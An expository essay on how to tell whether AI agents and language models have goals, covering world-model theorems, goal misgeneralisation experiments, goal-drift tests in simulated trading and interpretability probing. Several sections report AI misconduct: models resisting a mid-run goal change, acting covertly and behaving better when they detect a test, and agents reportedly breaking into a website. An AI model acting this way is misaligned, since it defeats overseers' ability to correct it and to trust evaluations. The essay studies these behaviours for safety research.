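Suppose pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and *δ* is 0.1. The error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. At depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.06 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, so an agent with some competence at long-range goals needs accurate knowledge even if it often fails.

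We can recover the probability by offering the agent choices, without looking inside it. For example, an artificial mouse might have to press the lever ten times, returning to it after each press. We give it the goal "either the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times", and require it to commit to one option at the start by turning left for the first or right for the second.

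With *r* at 6, "more than 6" comes true 65 per cent of the time, so the mouse should turn right. With *r* at 7, "at most 7" comes true 62 per cent of the time, so it should turn left. If we see it switch between 6 and 7, we can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, a switch between 69 and 70 would narrow the range to between 0.69 and 0.70. A less competent mouse may switch at the wrong value of *r*, but the limit on its failures also limits how far the switch can be from the right value. Repeating the procedure for each transition gives the whole world model.

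Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal has to be achieved immediately after the agent's first action, even a perfect policy reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. A mouse choosing between two levers that may each drop cheese at once only has to know which one is more likely to do so. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1.

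The theorem applies only to agents that see everything and never act at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both restrictions. It also proves that agents less general than the original theorem required contain enough information to recover a model.

But the proof shows that the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that someone could work out the transition probabilities from its policy. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent stores those probabilities anywhere in particular or uses them to plan. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history would have the same policy as a planner, and so would contain a world model in the same sense. Defenders of the representational account who want to show that an internal state guides behaviour will need further evidence.

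The result also concerns new goals, whereas persistence concerns changes in the environment. Richens and colleagues describe an earlier theorem, by Richens and Tom Everitt, that is closer to persistence. Under this theorem, an agent that adapts to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, which captures what affects what in the environment. The accumulating heater copes with a cold front and an open vent, but one number is enough for such a tiny range of shifts.

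### Representing the environment and representing the goal

When these results show that a system has a model, it is a model of the environment, but the representational account requires a state that represents the outcome the system pursues.

The accumulating heater shows the difference. Its equation contains the number 20, but the machine needn't store it. It could use a strip of two metals that lies flat at 20 degrees and bends one way when colder and the other when warmer, with a motor that adjusts the heating according to the bend. This heater has a changing internal state, *z*, that tracks the disturbance, but its target is implicit in the shape of the strip. If we counted that shape as a representation, we would have to count the shape of the ball's bowl too.

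If the proportional heater's user sets a dial, and a circuit compares the stored setting with the thermometer's reading, the heater has the kind of goal signal that Adams found in a cruise control. But it has no state that tracks the cold front separately from the room's present temperature. So a system can represent its goal without representing the disturbance, and vice versa.

*E. coli* resembles the heater with the metal strip. In a model that Sontag discusses, the bacterium's receptor activity returns to the same level after any lasting change in the concentration of an external chemical. The accumulating quantity is the total number of receptors, which rises when activity is too low and falls when it is too high. The target level is the sum of two constants in the equations for how fast receptors appear. Nothing in the model stores the target and compares it with the current activity.

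*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them sensibly as it receives new information. A separate part of the interpretation specifies which states of the environment would satisfy the regulator's goal.

Suppose a room warms by one degree each minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree each minute when it is off. The heater switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and otherwise stays as it is. Once the temperature is in that range, it is always 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when the heater is off. We can therefore treat the heater as believing "19 or 20" when it is on and "20 or 21" when it is off, and each new thermometer reading updates this belief correctly.

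The heater's goal might be to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, 19 and 25, or 10 and 30. The heater achieves all three, and the theorem applies whichever we choose. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer supplies the goal, perhaps because she designed the system or has a hypothesis about how it evolved. A defender of the behavioural account can narrow the choice by starting the room at 27 degrees. The heater stays off until the room cools to 19, although 27 was already within the widest range.

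They also accept that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, but it has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with a state that changes with every clue. Because the theorem covers both, it is closer to the intentional account than to the representational one.

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the goal is an input. They describe a triangle of problems in which any two of environment, goal and policy determine the third, given suitable assumptions. Planning derives a policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and their own method derives the environment from the policy and the goal. The theorem assumes that an agent that takes instructions is sensitive to the goals people give it, since it must respond differently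 to different instructions. It does not establish what the agent would pursue without instructions.

The same world model can serve opposite goals. An artificial mouse whose world model included every wall on its grid and the probability that each door would open could use that model to reach the cheese or to stay as far from the cheese as possible. Someone who recovered the model from the mouse could predict how well it would achieve either goal, but would need other evidence to tell which goal it would pursue.

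## What do disturbance tests show about trained agents?

Moving the cheese is the obvious way to test whether an artificial mouse is pursuing it. Researchers first ran experiments of this kind on trained networks in 2021, and these still provide the clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that training did not reward.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. The agent learned to do this reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still coped with the obstacles but generally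 ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

During training, the agent could get the coin and go right with the same moves. Moving the coin is a disturbance to the goal of getting it, because an agent that keeps running right may miss it. The agent did not compensate when the coin was moved, but it did compensate for monsters and pits that would have kept it from the right-hand end. So on the behavioural account, its goal was to go right. It resembles the mouse that always went left whatever happened to the cheese.

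Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in three other games.

| Game | In training | In testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
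| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so most of the task was finding them. In testing, half of the keys had no chest to open. The agent sometimes even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

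Success rates in these tests are easy to misread as evidence of a goal. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the first experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.50 per cent, because it ran into many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and pits. The agent's behaviour in one level is stronger evidence about its goal than its overall success rate. It jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

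Langosco and colleagues instead worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed slightly less often, so the coin may have influenced it a little. The second maze needs a similar check. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reproduced the preference for the gem in a smaller maze, points out that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

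The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted the goal "go right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall, since the coin had always been next to one. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

They found something different in the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. Training uses these estimates to adjust the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so an agent that sought the situation with the highest estimate would have stopped at the wall.

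### How much variation does training need?

If an agent learns the wrong goal because two goals coincided in training, separating them in training often works. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went after coins anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region in the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

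Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variation may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing because the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most one point in each of those levels, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may produce the corner-seeking mouse.

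Their alternative is to train against an adversary, a second procedure that tries to choose the levels where the mouse's regret is largest. Regret is the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible one. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable also scores within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the levels.

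In their experiments, ordinary training led to the wrong goal in two of three environments until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. But the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, and when its estimates were poor in a version of keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training.

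The adversary in effect automates the experimenter's search for disturbances that the agent fails to compensate for. Nobody has to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, which is an advantage over tests that people design. However, the adversary must be able to produce the relevant levels, and someone has to supply the correct reward in them. For an agent that will work among people, both are much harder than moving a piece of cheese.

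### A network with more than one goal

A later study also complicated the finding from the first maze experiment that the agent goes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. In 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

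The network's other runs followed a pattern. From three distances, Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the point where the paths separated. The straight-line distance from that point to the cheese seemed to matter as well as the number of steps. That is odd for a maze-solver, since cheese on the other side of a wall may be close in a straight line but a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that nearby cheese activates one of them.

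The behavioural account can easily describe this network. Its behaviour is directively correlated with the cheese's position over a range of mazes where the cheese is close by, but mostly not over a range where the cheese is far away. Any single goal assigned to the network for all mazes will therefore fit badly, and an experimenter who tried only a few mazes could have concluded either that it pursues the cheese or that it doesn't.

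### Ability and goal

An agent may score badly in a new situation because it has the wrong goal or because it has become incompetent. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. On their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new situation but the agent hypothesis still explains its behaviour better than the device hypothesis. They tested this definition on artificial examples in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

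Language models present the opposite difficulty. We usually know which goal the user has given them, but when they do a task badly we can't tell whether they lacked the ability or didn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the two separately. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*actual* − *random*) / (*capable* − *random*).

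Here *actual* is the model's average score on a task, *random* is the average score from choosing actions at random, and *capable* is what the model would score if it made full use of its relevant abilities. GD is 1 for a model that does as well as it can, even if its score is low, and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

To estimate *capable*, they split a task into parts and test the model on each one separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. A separate test covers only the relevant ability, estimating a block's height. A simulation then adds the model's errors from that test to the real heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and records the height of the resulting tower.

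Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. The possible two-block towers are 14, 16 and 18 centimetres high, so random choice averages 16. If the simulation averages 17.6 and the model's real towers average 16.8, the model's gain over chance is half the simulated gain, so GD is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5.

There were three other main tasks. The first was to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The second was to do this and then build the towers despite random mishaps and distracting text. The third was the same as the second, except that the models weren't given the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first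 step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

No model built the equal towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others on the larger task, so its GD was lower. The score therefore measured more than skill. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test closer to persistence, in which a tower collapsed at a certain height and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little.

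The simpler explanation that models get worse as a conversation gets longer does not fully explain the Gemini models' results on the undivided task. When Everitt and colleagues led the models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task.

These results do not show that the models lacked a strong goal. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and a model with those goals would measure each block once and move on. Everitt and colleagues say that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. The method also assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model did not try its hardest in the separate measuring test, the method would underestimate its ability and overestimate its GD.

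### Pressure on an assigned goal

Other experiments test whether a language model keeps the goal it was given. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues had models manage investments in a simulated stock market. They used the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to tell the model either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. They then used messages within the simulation to press it to do the opposite. Every model they tested showed some "goal drift", and the amount changed when the prompt included an instruction to ignore competing objectives.

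Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated this with newer models, measuring drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*aligned* − *misaligned*) / *total*,

where *aligned* is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, *misaligned* is the money in stocks that don't, and *total* is the whole budget. A model with 70 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3. One with half in the right stocks and half in cash has a drift of 0.25, since money it hasn't invested counts as half a mistake.

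GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure to abandon its goal of maximising profit. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed drift at or near zero for all 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over a conversation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The system prompt still contained the instruction to maximise profit, but the earlier actions in the conversation departed from it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued that pattern and drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

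In another experiment, the instructions were to minimise emissions and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini carried out the first phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. A clearer prompt can remove some of this behaviour. In an earlier test, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt had no explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including money already invested, but stopped drifting when that instruction was added.

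Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. This counts as a failure to follow instructions but a success at persisting towards profit, so a drift score depends on which goal we count as the model's own. Such persistence is worrying for anybody who wants to correct an agent after it has started work.

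These pressures also differ from moving a coin, which makes the old behaviour ineffective but leaves open what the agent wants. A persuasive message may change what it wants. The cat at the mousehole forgot the mouse when its owner put down salmon, but it had been after the mouse until then. Likewise, a model that drifts after thirty messages may have had the assigned goal at the start. The drift shows that the goal was easy to dislodge, which matters a great deal to someone who has left the model in charge of a fund.

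### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A misaligned goal should produce errors that all point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of what models get wrong has this pattern. They use a standard division of error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a robot should stop at a mark on the floor, and we measure error as the average squared distance from the mark, which equals squared bias plus variance. A robot that always stops 3 metres to the left has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. One that stops 3 metres to the left or right with equal probability is at the mark on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 9 and an error-incoherence of 1. A third robot, which stops 2 or 4 metres to the left with equal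 probability, has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1. Variance is then 1 of its total error of 10, so its error-incoherence is 0.1.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about how an AI system should behave. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

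Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

I think this inference goes further than the measurements. Bias and variance are measured relative to a target, which here is the correct answer or a working program. An agent that wanted a program to fail might plant a different fault in it each time. Its errors would vary a lot between attempts and would be scored as largely incoherent, even though the agent was reaching the same outcome by different routes, which is what plasticity means. To detect such an agent, we would have to measure how consistently it reached the outcome it wanted. Most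 of the errors in these experiments are probably ordinary mistakes. High incoherence makes it unlikely that a model is aiming at one particular wrong answer, but it doesn't exclude a goal that many different wrong answers would serve.

### What behaviour can identify in principle

All these tests use a limited set of situations. Two mathematical results concern how much an observer could learn with better ones.

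Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always acts optimally for some reward function, which assigns a number to each state of its environment. An observer who sees the agent act in one environment usually can't identify the function, for three reasons. If the reward is the same in every state, the agent has no preferences and may do anything, including what an agent that is rewarded for reaching cheese would do. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, as it is for utilities. And two meaningfully different reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in that environment, as "get the coin" and "go right" did.

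No experiment can remove the first two kinds of ambiguity, but Amin and Singh argue that they are superficial. An experimenter who can choose the environments can remove the third kind, which is the one that matters, provided the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

Suppose a mouse likes room A least and room C most, so we can set their values at 0 and 1. To find the value of room B, we offer the mouse a choice between B and a door that leads to C with probability 0.5 and otherwise to A. If it chooses B, B is worth at least 0.5, and next time we set the probability at 0.75. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine the value of B to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that in general the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. They also show that an experimenter restricted to a fixed list of environments does nearly as well as possible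 by always choosing the one expected to give the most information.

This is the strongest support for the behavioural account in the literature on identifying goals, but it assumes an agent that never makes mistakes and has the same goals in every environment. The maze network meets neither condition. Straight-line distance affects its choices, which would not generally be true of an ideal maze-solver, and what it pursues depends on the maze. Investigators also often have to work with whatever an agent happened to do. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to infer what OpenAI's agents had been trying to achieve when they broke into the website Hugging Face.

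The second result, from Bellot and colleagues' *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), concerns prediction in new conditions. An agent's beliefs may fit everything in its training data and still differ from ours about what would happen if someone changed the environment.

Suppose an artificial mouse chooses between two levers, and a lamp was sometimes on during training. When the lamp was on, the left lever gave an average reward of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right lever gave 0.3. If someone now fixes the lamp so that it is always on, which lever will the mouse pull? The lamp may have increased the rewards itself, or it may just have tended to be on when the left lever's machine was full. The mouse could have learned either explanation from the data, but only the first implies that the left lever will keep giving such a high reward.

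If the lamp was on in a fraction *p* of training cases and a lever then paid *u* on average, the payoff that the mouse expects from that lever under the fixed lamp lies between

*pu* and *pu* + (1 − *p*).

The lower limit assumes that the lever would have given no reward whenever the lamp was off, and the upper limit assumes that it would have given a reward of 1 each time. (The full formula also accounts for what else the agent can see when it chooses.) With the lamp on in 90 per cent of cases, the mouse expects at least 0.72 from the left lever and at most 0.37 from the right, so we can predict that it won't pull the right one. With the lamp on in half the cases, it expects at least 0.40 from the left and at most 0.65 from the right, so we can't exclude either lever.

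Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the limits exclude at least one of its options. They state that the limits are tight, so better reasoning from the same data would not narrow them. In this example we knew the mouse's goal, and an observer who also had to infer it could predict less.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90 per cent of tests. Testers will see it break the rule in 1 per cent of their trials. Running more trials will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10 per cent.

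In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an experiment with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this awareness, models acted covertly less often if they thought they were in a test than if they didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

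The behavioural account defines a goal by what a system would do over a range of possible conditions, including ordinary use. Whether the situation looks like a test is one of those conditions, like the position of the coin. A model that follows the rule only when it seems to be tested therefore doesn't have the goal under this definition, even if it passes every test. Such a model doesn't refute the account. Testers wrongly credit it with the goal because their sample leaves out the conditions in which it stops following the rule.

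If a model recognised every test, testers would have no data from situations that it took to be real. This corresponds to *p* = 0 in the lever example, where the limits for every option are 0 and 1 and the data exclude nothing. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to tell from real tasks, or by examining records of ordinary use. They can also vary the model's awareness directly, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, which treats awareness as another disturbance. None of these methods is foolproof, because testers have to know whether the model took a test to be real, and a model that has recognised a test may not mention it.

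Only cases like the lookup table and the planner, which act alike in every situation, challenge the definition itself. A model that can recognise a test poses a much more ordinary problem, since it does behave differently in some situations and the difficulty is finding them.

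## Can looking inside a network settle what its goal is?

A model that can detect tests may behave well throughout them, but its internal activity could still reveal its goal. To find a goal in that activity, researchers have to work out what the numbers in the network represent and which ones affect its behaviour.

### Reading activity and replacing it

Researchers train probes to find out what information a network's activity carries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. To test whether its first hidden layer carries information about the input's language, we run many sentences through the model, record the layer's activity for each one and label it "English" or "French". We then train a probe to predict the label from the activity. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer carries that information.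 The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each label by multiplying every number in the activity by a weight and adding up the results.

A network can carry information that makes no difference to its behaviour. Suppose an artificial mouse's network computes a number *a*, which is +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and a number *b*, which is always +1. The mouse goes right if 0 × *a* + 1 × *b* is positive, so it always goes right. A probe could read the cheese's position perfectly from *a*, although the mouse ignores it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such information "leftover" when it remains from earlier processing and later steps never use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports a similar case in real models, in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's activity when the model's answer was false.

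Another problem with larger probes is that they can learn the task themselves, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes. If a network's activity contains the positions of the mouse and the cheese, a large probe could calculate the route between them even if the network never did.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its activity and watch what it does. The usual method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with two prompts:

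1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activity.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activity at one place in the network with the saved activity from the same place.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replaced activity was enough to cause the change in that context. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere, or the network had another copy of it. In the mouse's network, changing *a* has no effect, but changing *b* to −1 sends the mouse left.

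That last change also shows a weakness of such experiments, because *b* is never −1 when the network runs normally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, focus on the version that copies activity from a run on another input, so each copied value is one the network does produce. Even so, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different methods and measures of success could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

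### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with both of these methods. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights are public. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square. It had to choose one move at a time and reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

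In open grids all the model's moves were optimal, but in mazes only 66.6 per cent were. Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to performance. An agent that had learned "go right", like the one in CoinRun, would have failed many of these tests. This is good evidence that the model's moves depended on where the goal was.

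In other grids, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas an agent unaffected by keys would probably have chosen each route about equally often.

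Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not completely suppress this association. On the behavioural account, the model persisted strongly in heading for the goal square and had a weak tendency to approach keys, and none of these tests required looking inside the model.

### Maps, plans and patches

A wrong move can be sensible for an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings, as when a mouse follows the smell of cheese rubbed on an empty wall. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to find out how the model represented each grid. They recorded its activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason, and trained a probe to predict from this activity what any given square contained. They applied the probe to every square to produce a map.

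A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its accuracy was highest on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The probe's maps often showed the goal in several neighbouring squares and were poor at locating walls, but its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids.

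Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The larger probe may also have done some computation that the model doesn't do. All its information about the grid came from the model's activity, so that activity must contain information about the goal's position. But the probe might have worked out the position by combining pieces of information that the model never combines.

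Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would be optimal if each map were accurate. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the map. The figure ranged from 37.4 per cent in mazes to 88.4 per cent in nearly open grids. They infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

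This is some evidence for their explanation, but the model's moves fit the maps less well than they fit the real grid. About 87 per cent of moves were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the maps. If the maps accurately recorded what the model believed, its moves should have fitted them at least as well as the real grid. In the smallest grids, 86.6 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the real grid, while only 48.3 per cent of those that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. In the largest grids, the figures were 61.1 and 60.1 per cent.

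Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blurring, since they had to choose one square for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed for the three, five or ten most likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But if a move only has to be optimal for one position on the list, a longer list will make more moves look optimal, even if the extra positions have nothing to do with what the model believes.

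The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the model's activity. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones.

| What the decoder had to get right | Activity before reasoning | Activity after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

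Larger decoders were not consistently better, which suggests that the decoders were reading plans from the model's activity and not solving the grids themselves. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's activity shifts during reasoning from the grid's layout towards the choice of the next move.

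The patching experiments were meant to show whether any of this information affected what the model did. The researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activity from one grid's run into the other's, at one of three layers. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's move. Copying activity at all layers together did change it, but only when the researchers did this at the part of the prompt that contained the grid or just before the model gave its answer.

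Patching every layer at the grid's own position in the prompt is close to showing the model the other grid, so its success tells us little about how the model chooses. It matters more that the other patches failed, because they covered the places where the researchers had read the maps. The model can look back at the grid while it reasons, so it may not use the information at the end of the prompt. That information may also be one of several copies, as Arghal and colleagues suggest when they say it is spread across layers. They call these experiments preliminary and say that causal links remain to be established.

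Better patching results would still not show that the model represents the square as its goal. The probe found the square labelled as the goal in the prompt, but the model would need to represent that square's location even if it were instructed to avoid it. The theorem on world models has the same limitation, since it shows what an agent knows about its environment and not what it wants. A useful further experiment would keep the grid the same and change the instruction from "reach this square" to "avoid this square". Activity that changed with the instruction, and reversed the model's behaviour when copied from one run to the other, would be a much better candidate for a representation of the goal.

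### Networks that researchers could steer

Researchers have found stronger causal evidence in smaller networks. Mini and colleagues studied the maze network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Its activity about halfway through forms 128 "channels", each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 in which high values followed the cheese.

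They then replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze, and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influenced the network's choice mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though something else they carried also had a small effect.

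Mini and colleagues could steer the network by setting one number in one channel to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding place instead of to the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

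In another experiment, the researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity, then subtracted that change while the network was running. The network became much less likely to head for the cheese. According to Mini and colleagues, this was often equivalent to stopping it from perceiving the cheese. The edits therefore seem to have changed where the network "thought" the cheese was, not how much it wanted cheese. Rubbing cheese on the wrong wall would mislead a mouse in a similar way.

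Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, which is reasonable because the network moved towards the places they indicated. If it had moved away from those places, the same channels would have represented something to avoid. The numbers in the channels could have been identical in both cases, so to tell whether they represent a goal or something to avoid, we need to know what the rest of the network does with them.

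Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans that they could change in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned from rewards, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game.

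The researchers trained small linear probes, with as few as 160 weights, on the agent's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given the board instead, so the agent had apparently already worked out much of what the probes had to predict.

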